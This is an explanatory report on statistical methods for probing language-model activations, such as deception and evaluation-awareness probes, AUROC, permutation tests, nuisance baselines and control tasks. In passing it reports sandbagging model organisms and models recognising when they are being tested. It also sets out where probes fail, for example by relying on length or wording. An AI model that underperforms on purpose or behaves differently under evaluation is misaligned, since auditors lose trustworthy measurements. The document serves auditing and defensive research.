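# Choosing control sets for residual and probing tests of neural network representations

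## What probes and residual tests measure

Probing is used to find out what information a neural network carries as it processes a text. An analyst records the numbers the network computes at an intermediate stage, labels each text by a property of interest (such as honest or deceptive), and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe also does well on texts outside its training data, the numbers may encode the property itself or only something correlated with it, such as the text's length, topic or formatting. To tell these apart, the analyst compares the result against a control set, which can be other data, other labels, another network or a simpler set of features.

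Auditors mostly examine a model's internals when its outputs leave a question open. The UK's AI Security Institute tried probes in an exercise on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) because reading transcripts had not separated ordinary models from ones that a red team had trained to imitate weaker models. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes for flagging deceptive answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) probed six open-weight models for an internal difference between processing a test and processing an ordinary request. It mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model stated too often that it was being tested. Developers also run such checks on their own models.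 Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint, looked for traces of benchmark contamination (training a model on items later used to test it), but its method could not establish any.

### Activations and the residual stream

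A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, or internal representation.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step from one layer to the next as

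$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention output is added. The attention module (Attn) moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that these modules update from layer to layer is called the residual stream. After layer 20, it equals the initial embedding plus forty additions, two per layer. Information about which word was at which position can therefore persist into later layers unless a later addition cancels it, and a probe at layer 20 may detect it.

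The result can depend on which layer and token position the analyst examines. In Nemotron3-49B, Heidari and colleagues found that the last token separated test prompts from ordinary ones well in the earliest layers but hardly at all in later ones. When they averaged over all the tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe computes a score from an activation $h$ by multiplying each of its entries by a weight and adding everything up:

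$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that make the scores best match the labels. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

An activation may have 4,000 entries when the analyst has only 400 texts. With more weights than texts, a linear probe can nearly always reproduce its training labels exactly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out items counts as evidence. Braun follows the common practice of splitting the items into, say, five parts, fitting the probe on four, scoring the fifth, and rotating until every item has a score from a probe that was not trained on it. Any rescaling of the activations has to be calculated from the training parts alone, or information about the held-out items leaks into the fit.

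Some probes use a direction computed by averaging instead of fitting. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of short prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction, then scored different prompts along it. This method can work well. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model with a planted backdoor, in which a direction built from "yes" and "no" answers to a question about doing something dangerous identified the triggered inputs almost perfectly.

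High held-out accuracy shows that an analyst can decode the property, or something correlated with it, from the activations, but not that the network uses the information. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may never draw on it. Accuracy also depends on the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post based on Hewitt and Liang's 2019 paper about control tasks (tasks with randomly assigned labels), compares probing to training a classifier to label a camera's pictures, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise objects. A flexible enough probe can likewise do the recognising itself. Keeping the probe linear limits this but doesn't rule it out.

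### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Plain accuracy misleads when the groups differ in size. With 90 honest transcripts and 10 deceptive ones, a classifier that calls all of them honest is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the share of each group that the classifier gets right, which here gives (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50, the same as expected from random guessing.

Suppose a probe scores three deceptive transcripts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The analyst needs a threshold to turn these scores into verdicts. Braun avoids tuning the threshold on the same data by using the median of all the scores, which is 0.5 here. Two of the three deceptive transcripts score above the median and two of the three honest ones score below it, so balanced accuracy is 0.67.

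AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots the share of deceptive transcripts caught against the share of honest ones wrongly flagged, as the threshold slides from high to low. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Six transcripts make nine such pairs. The 0.9 beats all three honest scores, while the 0.6 and the 0.4 beat two each. That is seven pairs out of nine, or 0.78. (Many papers write AUC for the same quantity.)

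An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank negative items above positive ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on four benchmarks. The best has a median AUROC of 0.661, so it orders about two pairs in three correctly. Four of the others fall below chance on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

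Heidari and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.7 in all six of their models, at the best layer of each. A baseline of 0.5 is too low for these scores, because the best of several dozen noisy scores will be somewhat above 0.5 even if no layer carries any information.

### P-values, false positives and power

Any score from a finite sample varies by chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no effect. A permutation test estimates it by shuffling the labels, refitting the probe and recomputing the score many times. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles match or beat the real score, the p-value is $(1+k)/(1+B)$. The ones are added because the real labelling is itself one of the possible arrangements. For example, if 19 of 999 shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, p = 20/1000 = 0.02.

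The false positive rate is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. If the test is sound, an auditor who reports an effect whenever p is 0.05 or less should be wrong in about 5% of the audits where there is no effect. (Engineers also use the term for the share of honest answers that a single probe flags.) Power is how often the test reports an effect of a given size when one exists. In Braun's simulations, which used synthetic activations, power reached 0.8 only once accuracy at the peak layer exceeded accuracy at the embedding by roughly one to two percentage points. A test will usually miss effects much smaller than the size at which its power reaches 0.8.

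### A probe that relies on length

None of these methods protects against mistaking some other real difference between the groups for the one being studied. In an invented example, an auditor has 200 honest and 200 deceptive transcripts. The deceptive ones average 450 tokens and the honest ones 300, and lengths in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100. A rule based only on length, which labels every transcript over 375 tokens deceptive, gets about 155 of the 200 right in each group. Its balanced accuracy is 0.775, and ranking the transcripts by length gives an AUROC of 0.86.

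The auditor then trains a linear probe on the activations and gets the same two figures. The probe may well have detected length rather than deception, since the score would be the same either way. Activations can carry information about length, and early probing studies set out to extract it, as Barez and colleagues recount.

Held-out scoring doesn't help, because the held-out transcripts have the same gap in length as the training ones. A p-value from shuffling the labels doesn't help either. Shuffled labels would give balanced accuracies scattered around 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.025, so none of 999 shuffles would come near 0.775, and p would be 0.001, the smallest value that 999 shuffles allow. This correctly rejects the hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to the labels, but the auditor wanted to reject the hypothesis that they are unrelated after accounting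 for length.

If the probe relies on length alone, it will fail when the lengths change. It would score 0.5 on transcripts of equal length, and it would flag about three quarters of a batch of honest answers averaging 450 tokens as deceptive. The underlying fault is in the data. The two sets are not exchangeable, because counting tokens would distinguish them even if there were no deception in either.

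### The residual test

A residual test is meant to answer the auditor's actual question. The term has no settled meaning in the literature, so this report uses it for a test of whether activations still separate two groups after the analyst has accounted for what a declared simpler baseline explains. "Residual" has its statistical sense of what remains of a measurement after subtracting a prediction. It does not refer to the residual stream, which is a place in the network from which an analyst can take activations, though an analyst can run a residual test on those activations, as Braun does.

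The simplest version subtracts one score from another. Braun trains a second probe on nuisance variables, features such as length or format that differ between the groups but are not the property under test, and defines excess separability at layer $\ell$ as

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{BA}_\ell - \mathrm{BA}_{\mathrm{nuis}}$$

where BA stands for balanced accuracy. In the invented example the length rule can serve as the baseline, and the excess is 0.775 − 0.775 = 0. Had the probe scored 0.82, it would have classified 328 transcripts correctly against 310 for the length rule. Those eighteen extra transcripts would be the whole of the evidence for deception, and some other difference between the groups could still account for them. Braun reports the excess but does not use it as the test statistic, because its size also depends on how many features the analyst puts into the baseline.

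Another method is matching, in which the analyst discards transcripts until the two groups have the same distribution of lengths, then scores the probe on the rest. This controls only for length, so the probe may still rely on other differences between the groups. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe on a small Qwen model that still separated lies from honest answers perfectly after the researchers equalised length. They concede that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the template used to produce the lies.

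How much a length baseline misses depends on the data. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, another single-author preprint, measured this on two datasets that other researchers use to score probes. The first has 400 items labelled as testing or deployment. Length alone separates them with an AUROC of only 0.595, so an auditor who checked only length would find little to worry about, but a classifier that sees only which words occur in each prompt reaches 0.993. The second dataset contrasts harmful with harmless instructions. Length alone gives 0.799 there, close to the result for the invented transcripts, and word counts again give 0.993. Noël does not claim that the text classifier beats the probes, since it trained on each set's labels and the probes did not. The results show that a probe could score very well on either dataset by responding to wording.

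## Stating the claim and choosing the control it needs

Things other than length and wording can also raise a probe's score, and which ones matter depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to draw. The first step, before collecting any data, is therefore to write down the claim and every explanation that would give the same score if the claim were false. An auditor who lists the explanations afterwards can easily leave out the ones that the data fail to rule out.

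In the preprint *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asks investigators to register the target, the comparison, the null model (the results expected if there is no effect) and the strongest claim a positive result would permit. Sion's experiments show how specific the comparison has to be. A language model picked a path in a small symbolic world described in text, and Sion tested whether its activations before it answered contained a path it did not pick. The rival explanation was that a decoder could predict that path from the prompt and the choice. In the registered test, the probe reached a paired accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs, while a baseline given only the text and the choice reached 0.195.

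A follow-up had another rival explanation, because a probe that identifies the chosen path can identify the unchosen one by elimination. Sion built pairs of worlds with the same choice, the same two unchosen candidates and identical internal vectors for those candidates. The worlds in each pair differed only in which candidate led onward. A decoder that uses only the identical parts must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in at most one and cannot average above 0.5. The probe scored 0.521 (p = 0.18), which is not a detection. Even a high score would have ruled out only decoders limited to the identical parts, because the two prompts still differed in at least one rule, which the probe could have responded to.

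### Five claims and their rivals

Most probing results are used to support one of five claims. Each claim has its own main alternative explanation, and a control that addresses one alternative may not address another.

| Claim | Main rival explanation | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be decoded from the activations | The probe fitted noise, or information leaked from the test items | Held-out scoring with related items kept together; the same pipeline on random labels |
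| Training put it there | The input tokens already carry it, and an untrained network would pass it on | The same architecture with random weights |
| The model treats these items differently because it saw them in training | The two sets differ as text, or one is easier | An exchangeable reference set, checked with a blind classifier; activations from the question only |
| The probe reads this property and not a correlate | Length, topic, wording or template | Matched sets, a nuisance baseline, and items that have the correlate but lack the property |
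| The model uses it | The information is present but later layers ignore it | An intervention that changes the activation and checks the output |

A near-perfect probe score can establish one of these claims without establishing the others. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes separated "honest" from "dishonest" activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 at the best layer of every model. With shuffled labels, the AUROC was 0.495 to 0.500, so the difference can almost certainly be decoded.

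It is less clear whether training on wrong answers produced the honesty signal. The same procedure reached 0.725 to 0.838 on the models before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning added a good deal. But Zolfaghari also fine-tuned two control copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and a probe distinguished those copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves a detectable mark whatever the data contain. Zolfaghari argues that this mark is largely separate from the honesty signal because the two directions barely overlap (mean cosine similarity below 0.05). This is weak evidence, because each pair of copies may differ in its own accidental way, and two accidental directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also barely overlap.

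In the controls for correlates, response length alone scored 0.487 to 0.522, which rules length out. But the probe's score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions, so the probe depended heavily on wording. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction produced no reliable evidence for or against the model using that direction.

### Four ways a finding can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted the photographs' emotional content. The paper reports similar results from a language model with random weights, and distinguishes four failures that people tend to group together as fragility.

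**Estimation error** occurs when a result varies with the random seed, dataset or settings, or when the analyst runs many tests without correcting for their number, as in the dead salmon fMRI study. Repeated runs, error bars and multiple-comparison corrections address it.

**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly. A linear probe may score near chance on a property that the network encodes nonlinearly, so a low score does not show that the information is absent. Sion cites the board position in a model trained on Othello moves as an example of nonlinear encoding.

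**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Deception and length both explain the 400 invented transcripts, and ten thousand more of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. The paper works through a small network that copies an input bit to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. An account in which only A matters and an account in which only B matters both predict every output correctly. They are also equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. But if an analyst forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the B-only account predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only account in the same way. The equivalent test for a probe uses data in which deception and length don't go together, such as long honest transcripts and short deceptive ones.

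A claim can fail to match the quantity measured, as when a researcher measures that a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) acknowledges this possibility for its own probes, which predict the rhyme of a coming line from the activation at the line break. The line-break position may simply attend to the earlier rhyme word and so carry information about it, without any later step using it.

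*Dead Salmons* treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental of the four problems, because better error estimates do not resolve it. It is also the easiest for an auditor to catch at the planning stage. The auditor can check, for each rival explanation on the list, whether any possible outcome of the experiment would count against it. If none would, the auditor needs a different control set.

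Researchers can also fix a mismatch between claim and evidence by claiming less. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers who study human-like misbehaviour in AI to declare in advance which level of evidence they are aiming for: what the model does, what effect that has downstream, or why it happens. If the evidence does not support a conclusion, researchers then lower the conclusion to the level that it does support. Under this scheme, a probe's accuracy alone never supports a claim about a model's goals. Gupta and colleagues do not want the scheme to delay precautions, and they accept that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring or further investigation.

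### Where to read the activations

The claim also determines which token positions the auditor may use, most clearly in tests for benchmark contamination. A model trained on a benchmark's questions tends to answer more of them correctly. If the auditor appends the correct answer to each question and records the activation after it, the late layers reflect how much probability the model assigned to that answer. A probe can detect this, which is close to detecting whether the model would have answered correctly.

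Braun gives two objections to reading there. First, if the reference questions happen to be harder than the suspect ones, the probe will separate the sets by difficulty and the auditor will report contamination in a clean model. Second, matching the sets on difficulty does not solve the problem. Contamination raises a model's score on the suspect set, so the probe detects the higher score, which the auditor already knew about, and adds no independent evidence of its cause. Braun's rule is to read the activations before any token whose identity or scoring depends on the property under test. A contamination probe must therefore read only the question, including any instructions and answer options that come with it. An earlier detector by Liu and colleagues did nearly the opposite. It wrapped each text in a template that asked whether the statement was correct, and took the activation at the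 end.

So far, only argument supports the rule. Braun plans to test it on sets that differ in difficulty but not in training exposure. There is also evidence that the rule solves only part of the problem. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model had produced anything. They averaged these activations separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. The difference between the averages predicted success on new trivia questions and on other sets of factual questions, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It did not generalize to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though a probe trained on mathematics might do better.

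A question-only probe can still pick up how likely the model is to succeed, so the auditor still has to match the sets on difficulty. Braun's second objection also still partly holds, since contamination could raise both the success predicted from the activations and the model's actual success. Braun suggests also reporting results from positions after the answer, clearly labeled as a diagnostic. If these are much stronger than the question-only results, the probe at those positions is probably detecting competence.

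Other claims require reading other token positions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examines a model's state just before it responds to a conflict of values, so it uses the last token of the prompt. A monitor for deceptive answers has to read the answer, because that is where the deception occurs. Gupta and colleagues found that published deception probes use anything from the final token to the whole sequence, and they warn that averaging over a long response can dilute the signal from a short lie. A probe that reads the answer can also use any clues in its text, so the auditor should compare it with a classifier that reads the same text.

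### Fixing the analysis in advance

The invented example shows roughly how much an auditor can inflate a score by reporting only the best layer. Suppose the model has 40 layers, each with independent noise of the size found there (a standard deviation of 0.025). The best layer would score about 0.55 on average by chance, and the probability that at least one layer reaches p ≤ 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real probability is lower, but each further choice (last token or average, accuracy or AUROC) raises it. A larger sample does not lower it, because the noise and the margin above chance needed for significance shrink together. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) makes the general point that every decision based on the evaluation data carries information from those data into the model, whatever the sample size.

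An auditor who doesn't know which layer is right can still fix one before the test by choosing it on separate data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions only to choose the layer. An auditor with too few items to set some aside can use nested cross-validation, which makes each choice on an inner split of the training folds. *From Behavior to Mechanism* chose the strength of its probes' penalty on large weights this way, with 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers per activation. It then shuffled the labels 200 times at each layer and reran the whole procedure, including that choice, after each shuffle. Testing each layer separately doesn't correct for picking the best layer afterward, so an auditor who plans to do that should repeat the pick in every shuffle. Braun avoids choosing a layer by combining all the layers into one registered number.

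The test statistic and its null value need the same care. Sion first planned to count a pair of worlds as a success when the probe got both right, with a chance level of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Simulations of the null showed that this chance level was wrong. A decoder that always gives different answers in the two worlds, but guesses which answer belongs to which world, gets both right half the time and would have been counted as a detection. Sion switched to accuracy on single worlds, with a chance level of 0.5, before recording the activations for that experiment.

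Plans also fail in ways that nobody simulated. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a registered study of how models represent quantities, the rule for choosing a layer by probe fit broke down, and the registered prompt format produced 50% accuracy and a bias towards one answer position. The study changed the format and listed the deviations in an appendix, so readers can discount the affected results. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) goes further and labels every analysis as registered, as run under a rule written down before the result, as exploratory or as a pilot. One of its registered tests found a gain of 6.4 points, which could easily have been presented as a success if the plan had not required 8.25, and the paper records the outcome as unclear.

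### Keeping related items in one fold

Held-out scoring assumes that the held-out items are new to the probe. Suppose an auditor has five paraphrases of each question, all with the same label, and assigns them to five folds at random. When one paraphrase is held out, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − (1/5)⁴, or 99.8%. The probe can then predict the label from features that identify the question, without having learned to detect the property. The remedy is to put all paraphrases of a question in the same fold, before fitting anything. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out that making the folds later cannot remove information that an earlier step has used.

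In practice, grouping the folds often changes the score only slightly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, and keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Grouping by question lowered the AUROC of Zolfaghari's honesty probes by at most 0.0192. Each question there came with both a correct and an incorrect answer, so recognising the question would not have revealed the label, which may be why so little changed. In the comparison between the two control copies, however, near-identical activations had fallen on both sides of the split and leaked. Zolfaghari had to redo the comparison with grouped folds to establish that the AUROC was still 0.99 or higher without the leak.

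What counts as related depends on the claim. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict the motion of small drones, holds out whole flight recordings because its claim is about predicting new flights. Random splits, which the paper does not reject in general, may suit a claim about filling gaps within a known flight. By the same reasoning, a test of how training on wrong answers affects language models should hold out whole fine-tuned models. Grouping the questions cannot show whether Zolfaghari's probes found dishonesty or the mark of one particular training run, but a test could show this if it used several honest and several dishonest copies of each model and kept some copies back for testing.

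## Random labels and untrained networks as controls

Keeping related items in one fold works when the items fall into separate groups, but the same words recur in almost every text. With a part-of-speech probe, for example, "company" may appear in both the training and held-out sentences. If the probe learns a tag for each familiar word, it can score well even if the network has encoded little more than the identity of each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can gain from this memorization. They train the probe on a second task that uses the same words and label set but assigns each word a random label.

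### Building a control task

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The right tag can depend on context, since "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". Hewitt and Liang build the control task in four steps:

1. List every word type (distinct word) in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, using the tag frequencies of the real data so that the mix of labels stays similar.
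3. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

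The network cannot have learned the random tags, because they did not exist when it was trained. To predict them, a probe has to identify each word from its activation and map that word to its label. Its best possible score is therefore the share of held-out tokens whose word also occurs in the probe's training sentences, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

A permutation test shuffles the labels so that each occurrence gets its own random label. Nothing in the training sentences then helps with the held-out ones, and even a very flexible probe falls to chance, which makes the test a good check for leaks and noise. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same label, so it can also expose memorisation, but only if the same words appear in both the training and held-out folds. If an auditor gives each topic a random label but keeps each topic within one fold, any probe will score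 near chance on the control, and the auditor will learn nothing about its capacity to memorise.

Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
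| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probes scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and more than 20 points higher on the random ones, so their small advantage on the real tags may come from their flexibility. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the probe during training) was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help, and with two hidden layers it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

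Selectivity describes what a probe is able to do. A probe that could memorise the real tags may not have done it, so the linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 does not mean that only 26 points of its accuracy are genuine. The probes' mistakes give some further evidence. The multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself.

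A more selective probe can also be less accurate. In a second task, the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, and the control task attached each word type at random to itself, to the first word or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of 89.0. Hewitt and Liang accept that an analyst might choose the probe with a hidden layer here, since the bilinear probe seems unable to extract some of the information about sentence structure.

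### Description length

With selectivity, the analyst must tune the probe's size by hand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with description length, which accounts for the effort a probe needs. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to a receiver who has only the activations.

A probe shortens the message by predicting them. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, sending that label costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. At a probability of 0.5 the cost is 1 bit, and at 0.1 it is 3.3 bits. The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though, so its cost has to enter the total somehow. In the version that is easier to implement, the online code, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any model. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next,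 then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until no labels remain:

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of items in the first block, and $B_j$ is the $j$-th of the $S$ blocks. $q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks assigns to the correct label $y_i$ of activation $x_i$. A probe that needs many examples predicts poorly on the early blocks, which makes the code longer. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, directly includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and the two versions lead to the same conclusions.

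On the first contextual layer of ELMo, their two-layer probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a gap of under six points, but the online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At layer 0, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), presumably because one vector per word is enough to predict a label that never varies but not the tag of a word like "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Selectivity is negative there, yet the real tags still took fewer bits, 173 kilobits against 302.

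Voita and Titov report that description length stays stable across ten probe settings while accuracy does not, so using it removes much of the hand-tuning. But they had about 950,000 training labels, and their first block was 0.1% of the data. An auditor with 400 transcripts would need much coarser blocks, since 0.1% of 400 is less than one transcript. The result would then depend more on how the auditor chose the blocks.

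### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction that control tasks are meant to draw. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's expected loss cannot fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so an analyst should use the best one available, however complex. It also follows that a probe "learning the task" is the same thing as the representation encoding it.

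Pimentel and colleagues point out that, under their mutual-information definition, a network's activations never contain more information about the tags than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence and computation cannot add information. They also assume that no two tokens in context share exactly the same vector, which means no information is lost either. But randomly initialised layers would normally give every token a distinct vector too, so mutual information cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Training changes how easily a limited probe can extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues agree that this "ease of extraction" needs a formal definition, and description length is one candidate.

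*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) attributes the problem to the standard information-theoretic definitions, which assume that the true distribution is known. Under that assumption, examples provide no information and processing never helps, which is hard to reconcile with machine learning. An auditor with 400 labelled transcripts does not know the true distribution, so a representation that makes the label easy to extract is more useful to them than the raw text.

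In place of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function $\mathbf{c}$, which deliberately impoverishes the representation. They replace each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word, and measure the gain:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

Pimentel and colleagues measured the difference in loss between two probes, one using contextual vectors from BERT, an early transformer language model, and the other using a fixed vector for each word. They tested eleven languages. For parts of speech, the contextual vectors did better in only five. For grammatical dependencies, they did better in all the languages tested, by at most 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word alone supplies most of what a tagger needs, so tagging is not a very informative probing task.

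The true gain cannot be negative, but the estimate can be if one probe fits better than the other. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found that selectivity has a very similar error when it is also calculated from the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. Both estimates are good when the probe fits the real task and the control about equally well, so the choice between the two measures matters less than the dispute suggests. Which probe to use depends on the claim. The strongest probe is appropriate if an auditor claims only that someone could decode deception from the activations. If the claim is that the network has made deception easy to read, the probe has to stay simple, because a strong one could decode deception even when it is hard to read.

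### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe itself can learn a control task, so control accuracy should measure the probe's own ability to learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) relied on this reasoning in *Probing via Prompting* and found a contradiction. Instead of attaching a classifier to GPT-2, they trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the text so that the frozen model outputs the tag itself. They compared this prompting method with two ordinary probes, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

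| Method | Real tags, GPT-2 | Random tags, GPT-2 | Real tags, random copy | Random tags, random copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity (94.28 − 74.48 = 19.80) but the best by its score on the random copy. Its accuracy there is 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. The last column explains the conflict. Control accuracy would not change with the network if it depended only on the probe, but it was much lower on the random copy for all three methods.

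This is probably because a probe can recall a word's label only after identifying the word, which is easier from some activations than others. Hewitt and Liang had seen the same effect between ELMo's layers. Their linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggested that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

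An auditor should therefore not rank layers or networks by selectivity alone. Selectivity still seems to work for comparing ordinary probes on one set of activations. In Li and colleagues' figures, logistic regression is more selective than the multilayer probe and also recovers less from the randomly initialized copy of the network, so the two controls give the same ranking. Prompting is harder to judge because its trained vectors act through the network's own layers, so there is no separate probe to measure.

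### What the random labels should preserve

In an audit, the shortcut a probe uses is often something other than word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, were concerned that it might be position. They had two language models solve questions step by step and recorded the activation at every token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes predicted these labels on held-out questions with a mean AUROC across 25 tasks of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

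Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance just by estimating an activation's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of random labels to find out how much of the score this could explain.

The first kind of control gives each position one random label, fixed across all questions, much as Hewitt and Liang do with words. The control probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, so the activations carry some information about position. But the random labels remove the real pattern, in which success is more common at early positions. Recalling an arbitrary label for each position is a different problem from distinguishing early positions from late ones, so these scores do not show how much position helped the real probe.

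The second kind of control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at position 40 were labelled as recovering the answer before the shuffle, 30% still have that label afterwards, but they are a random 30%. A control probe can therefore predict the labels only by using the real relation between position and recovering the answer. The control probes scored 0.552 and 0.532, well below the real probes.

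The fixed labels were the tougher comparison on average, but this varied by task. For Qwen on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the real probe scored 0.801. The control scored about 0.54 with fixed labels and 0.59 with labels shuffled within position, so the fixed labels understated what position could explain. On a task about tracking three shuffled objects, the fixed labels overstated what position could explain, with a control score of about 0.71 compared with 0.53 for the shuffled labels.

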